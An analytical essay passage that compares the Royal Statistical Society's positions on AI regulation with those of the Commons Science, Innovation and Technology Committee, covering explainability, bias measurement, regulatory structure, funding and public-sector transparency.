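The Society based its 2026 recommendations on the broader claim that AI systems are fundamentally statistical. Its main reason was that LLMs work by predicting one word after another. This helps explain why a model sometimes cites sources that do not exist, since a made-up reference can be a likely continuation of the text. The Society also pointed out that performance can fall when new data differ from the training data, and that many systems learn correlations without learning causes. It acknowledged that AI also depends on computer science and other areas of mathematics.

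Knowing that a model predicts text is little help in judging what it can do, because that description fits both a phone keyboard that suggests the next word and a model that writes working software. A model may have to work out the mathematics to predict the next line of a correct proof, and calling its output a prediction does not show whether it did. Developers also train models further by rewarding good answers, so models learn only partly by imitating existing text.

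This is a serious problem for the Society's statement that AI is "fundamentally different to how humans think". That conclusion does not follow from the fact that a model predicts words. The statement could also mislead the people the Society wants to educate. Someone who learns that a chatbot only predicts words may be less likely to trust a source it invented, but may also underestimate what it can do.

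The objection weakens the Society's recommendations much less. Hospitals use statistics to compare surgeons' results without assuming that surgeons are statistical models, and evaluators can do the same with AI systems, however those systems work internally. If describing a model's mechanism reveals little about its abilities, the case for measuring them is stronger. In the August letter, the Society argued that AI systems are statistical by nature and that questions about their reliability are statistical questions. The second argument alone justifies the Society's request for more statisticians in regulation.

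## What the Committee concluded, and where it and the Society differed

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did not mention the Society, or anything it had published, in either report on AI governance. The Society does not appear in any of the 202 footnotes in the interim report or the 294 in the final report. In 2018, by contrast, the Committee had quoted the Society repeatedly on algorithms.

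Across its two reports, the Committee cited only 33 of the 112 entries in the final list of written evidence, so it could easily have left a Society submission uncited. The missing footnotes are therefore little evidence on their own, and the evidence lists are a better guide to whether the Society took part.

The Committee's final report quoted the House of Lords report on LLMs, which came from an inquiry to which the Society had given evidence. The Society's ideas might have reached the Committee this way, but the quoted passages, on black boxes and open-source models, contain nothing distinctive to the Society.

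The Government replied to the interim report in November 2023 and to the final report on 10 January 2025. Whittaker's summary of the second reply, in *Governance of AI*, does not mention the Society, though it could have left out a passing reference. Even a clear reference to the Society in either reply would not show that it had written to the Committee, because ministers already had the Society's response to their white paper.

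### Who made the case for testing

Several other bodies made points to the Committee that the Society was making elsewhere. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, came closest to the Society's views when it said that more complex models would need "a greater focus on testing, validation and explainability". Researchers and clinicians in Birmingham argued that explainability should not be an absolute requirement in medicine if a treatment or tool had proved safe and effective.

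| Sender | Reference | Interim report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority | GAI0125 | Not yet on the list | Quoted on testing |
| AI and Digital Healthcare Group, Birmingham | GAI0055 | Quoted on explainability | Not cited |
| British Standards Institution | GAI0028 | Not cited | Quoted on technical standards |
| National Physical Laboratory | GAI0053 | Not cited | Not cited |
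| Sense about Science | GAI0078 | Not cited | Not cited |

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, had more influence than the table shows. Tony Mansfield, an NPL scientist, gave evidence in person, and both reports cited the laboratory's study of police facial recognition. Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for the proper use of evidence, appears only in the lists.

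### Black boxes

By May 2024 the Committee had accepted that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable". It told regulators to prioritise testing and verifying outputs, but still wanted them to try to establish how models had reached those outputs. The Society wanted both testing and better explanation, so it differed from the Committee mainly on priorities.

The Committee's witnesses had disagreed more sharply about explainability. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, called the idea that future systems must be black boxes "a counsel of despair". Andrew Hopkins, whose company Exscientia uses AI to design drugs, said its models were not black boxes and that connecting a prediction to the data behind it was vital in science. But the law firm Burges Salmon submitted that the better a model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be.

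In its final report, the Committee relied partly on a paper that experts had prepared for that month's AI summit in Seoul. The experts wrote that researchers could not currently explain, in terms people could understand, how general-purpose models reach their outputs. This supports the Committee's claim about what models are like now, but not its claim about what they "will remain". Its advice to regulators still makes sense, since they have to deal with existing models.

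The Committee's position is harder to reconcile with what it said about human review. It wanted trained people to check every algorithmic decision in areas such as recruitment and insurance, but it also warned that a "human in the loop" might not be an adequate check on a complex model. If a model rejects a job applicant without an explanation, the reviewer can either trust the model's test results or read the application from scratch, which takes the time the model was supposed to save. This is a good reason to keep asking for explanations where a person has to review the result.

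Tests also do little for public trust if nobody outside can see them. The Committee had read press reports that only Google DeepMind had let the AI Safety Institute test a model before release. It asked the Government to say which models the institute had tested, what it had found and whether any developer had refused access. According to Whittaker, ministers replied that many of the details were commercially sensitive. The institute had published results for five models in May 2024, but all five were already available to the public. The Society's request for published validation evidence therefore matters more under the Committee's approach than it would if regulators could rely on explanations.

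The two positions still differed in late 2026. In April, the Society had continued to ask for a clear scientific mechanism behind the outputs of medical AI. Researchers could test whether such explanations help doctors by giving one group a system's recommendations and error rates, giving a second group an explanation as well, and counting how often each group was right or wrong to overrule the system. If the explanations made no difference, or persuaded doctors to accept more mistakes, the Committee's priorities would be right for that use.

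### Bias

In its interim report the Committee mostly described how biased data lead to biased systems, a problem it had already covered in 2018. In its final report it made two firm recommendations. The first was that organisations using AI should have their systems independently tested before putting them into service. The second was that developers and users should say what they had done about bias in the training data and publish statistics on bias in the outputs, much as companies report their pay gaps.

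This is closer to the Society's position than one might expect from the Committee's headline on bias, which is simply that developers and users should mitigate it. But the comparison with pay gaps is imperfect, because regulations set the formulas employers use to calculate their gender pay gap, whereas the Committee did not say which measure of bias companies should use. A developer could choose the measure on which its system looked fair, as in the invented reoffending example. The Society's complaint that ministers' definition of fairness was too vague therefore also applies to the Committee's proposal.

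The Committee's own evidence on facial recognition shows why such details matter. The software scores each passing face against a watchlist and alerts an officer if the score exceeds a threshold. As in medical imaging, a lower threshold means more false alarms. Mansfield told the Committee that the system showed a bias against black men and women at low thresholds, but that he believed the Metropolitan Police had not used such settings. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, said the bias was statistically significant below 0.6 and that the force had gone as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. The two accounts may both be right if the force had since raised its threshold. A published figure for bias would mean little unless the threshold was published with it.

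Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of intelligence, said that six deployments in 2023 had produced four correct alerts and no false ones. But four alerts are very few. If each is an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct alerts is about 40% to 100%. To judge the risk to passers-by, the Committee would also have needed to know how many faces the cameras had scanned, and how many belonged to each ethnic group.

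Whittaker mentions no plan for compulsory bias reports in his summary of the Government's 2025 reply. Ministers pointed instead to existing projects, including a consultation on the AI Management Essentials tool. In August 2026 the Society still wanted regulators to be able to demand evidence about bias, so there was probably no general duty to publish it.

Regulators could test how much the missing definition matters by scoring the same systems on several measures of bias. If the measures ranked the systems in roughly the same order, companies could start reporting without a long argument about fairness. If the rankings differed widely, somebody would have to choose a measure before reporting began.

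### One regulator or many

In August 2023 the Committee called sectoral regulation a sensible starting point, partly because new regulators take time to set up, but it thought the Government might need a stronger central body to coordinate the existing ones. During the inquiry the Society feared that splitting responsibility would not meet the scale of the challenge. It wanted central leadership, though it accepted that sector regulators had a role.

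Regulators' responsibilities often overlap. If a recruitment tool discriminates against women, the Information Commissioner may have an interest because the tool uses personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission may have one because the tool may break equality law. They could investigate separately, or each could wait for the other to act. The Committee proposed joint investigations, quicker referrals and more information sharing. It also asked the Government to check whether regulators had the powers they needed.

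In February 2024 ministers promised to carry out this check, known as a gap analysis, and to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators. Greg Clark, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, welcomed further details of the Government's approach, according to the Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. The Committee still thought the sectoral approach was right when it published its final report in May, according to its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. But it wanted the steering committee to be able to guide regulators and, where necessary, direct them.

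A steering committee that can direct regulators provides some of the central leadership the Society wanted. The Committee also said that the steering committee should respect regulators' independence, and it did not explain what would happen if a regulator refused a direction. How far the Committee and the Society differ depends largely on what would happen in that case.

The Committee became more cautious about legislation. In August 2023 it wanted an AI bill that November, and the bill might have required regulators to take the white paper's principles into account. Michelle Donelan told it in December that there would be no bill before the election. In May 2024 the Committee asked only that the next government stand ready to legislate and report to Parliament every quarter on whether the existing approach was working. MPs and staff would have needed expertise to judge those reports, and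 the Society had warned ministers in 2023 that select committees lacked it.

The new Labour government agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It planned binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Ministers still thought that existing regulators were best placed to apply the rules for most uses of AI. Hospitals, banks and schools would therefore stay under sectoral regulation, but the science department set up a central team to deal with AI risks.

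SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* reports that government departments would also ask regulators to report publicly on how they were promoting AI innovation. Such reports could be useful, but they would not show whether regulators were catching faulty systems. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a committee chair told the minister Kanishka Narayan at a later hearing that critics thought the action plan put innovation ahead of effective regulation.

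In July 2026, nearly three years after the Committee first recommended a gap analysis, the Society was still asking for a search for gaps between regulators. Either nobody had finished the work or the Society was not satisfied with the result.

Investigators could help settle the dispute by taking a sample of AI systems that had caused harm and checking which regulator, if any, had examined each one beforehand. If most had fallen between two regulators' remits, the Society's case for central leadership would be strong. If most had been within the remit of a single regulator that lacked the staff to notice the problem, more money would probably help more than a new structure.

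### Money and skills

Neither the Committee nor the Society thought that regulators had enough money. In February 2024 the Government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI expertise, which the Committee called "clearly insufficient". Ministers had asked 14 regulators for AI plans. The Committee calculated that if those regulators shared the money equally, each would get the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

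That comparison is striking but is a poor guide to what regulators need. An equal share for each regulator would be about £714,000. Assuming, for illustration, that a specialist costs £100,000 a year including overheads, each regulator could employ seven for one year or two for three years. Two specialists could be useful to a small regulator but would make little difference to a large one.

The Society had asked for the same amount, £10 million, to start its proposed Centre for AI Evaluation. On the same assumption, that would pay for about 33 people for three years. A single team of that size could develop testing methods that all 14 regulators could use, whereas 14 pairs of specialists would probably duplicate much of the work. But a central team would know less about banking or hospitals, and regulators would still need people who could apply its methods. This favours a shared centre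 to develop methods and some specialists in each regulator, but £10 million would not pay for both.

Even large regulators expected difficulty. The Society had pointed to Ofcom as a regulator that received extra money for its online safety work. But Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the Committee that the Treasury had held Ofcom to a flat cash cap for many years and that it would need new resources to do more on AI. The Committee suggested a levy on industry, which would partly answer Martin Goodson's objection at the Society's 2023 debate that public testing would amount to free product development for technology companies.

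In their 2025 reply, ministers promised funding to strengthen regulators' AI capabilities, but in August 2026 the Society said that the methods and skills needed for evaluation still lagged behind the regulatory framework. A better measure of the funding's effect than budgets would be to give regulators' staff validation reports with deliberate flaws, such as test data that overlap with the training data, and count how many they find.

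The Committee and the Society agreed more closely about education. The Committee wanted schools to teach children to engage critically with information from AI tools, and later said workers should be able to "ask the right questions of the technology". It did not say what those questions were. The ones the Society wanted users to learn to ask would partly fill that gap.

The Committee also wanted the Government's AI team to assess civil servants' AI skills. It made no similar recommendation about MPs or their staff.

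### The letter to the new chair

After the election, MPs chose Chi Onwurah to chair the Committee. The Royal Statistical Society (2024) wrote to her on 7 October to introduce its work on AI. Its chief executive, Sarah Cumbers, and its president, Andrew Garrett, offered to meet her staff and to provide the support of a new task force of AI practitioners and experts in ethics and governance.

The letter does not mention an earlier submission on AI governance. The Society would have had good reason to remind a new chair of one, so the omission is slight further evidence that it had sent nothing. The inquiry's page on Parliament's website lists neither the letter nor a reply, but the inquiry had ended in May, so they might not have been listed there anyway.

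Cumbers and Garrett repeated the requests in the Society's post-election briefings on open source and evaluation, and also asked for a public register of AI tools in the public sector. They said a register could help avoid controversies like the one over the 2020 exam grades.

The Committee had already made a similar recommendation about the register. Government departments had to publish details of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In May the Committee had asked ministers to extend the requirement to all public bodies that departments sponsor, from January 2025. That month the Government said it was making good progress with central departments and about 85 other bodies. It still only recommended the standard for the rest of the public sector.

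A register alone would not have prevented the trouble over exam grades, because the public already knew that the regulators were using statistical models. The Royal Statistical Society also wanted every tool that directly affected citizens to have a risk assessment setting out the model's limitations and the decisions behind it. Such an assessment would have been more useful than a register in 2020, when the regulators had not fully explained how uncertain the grades were.
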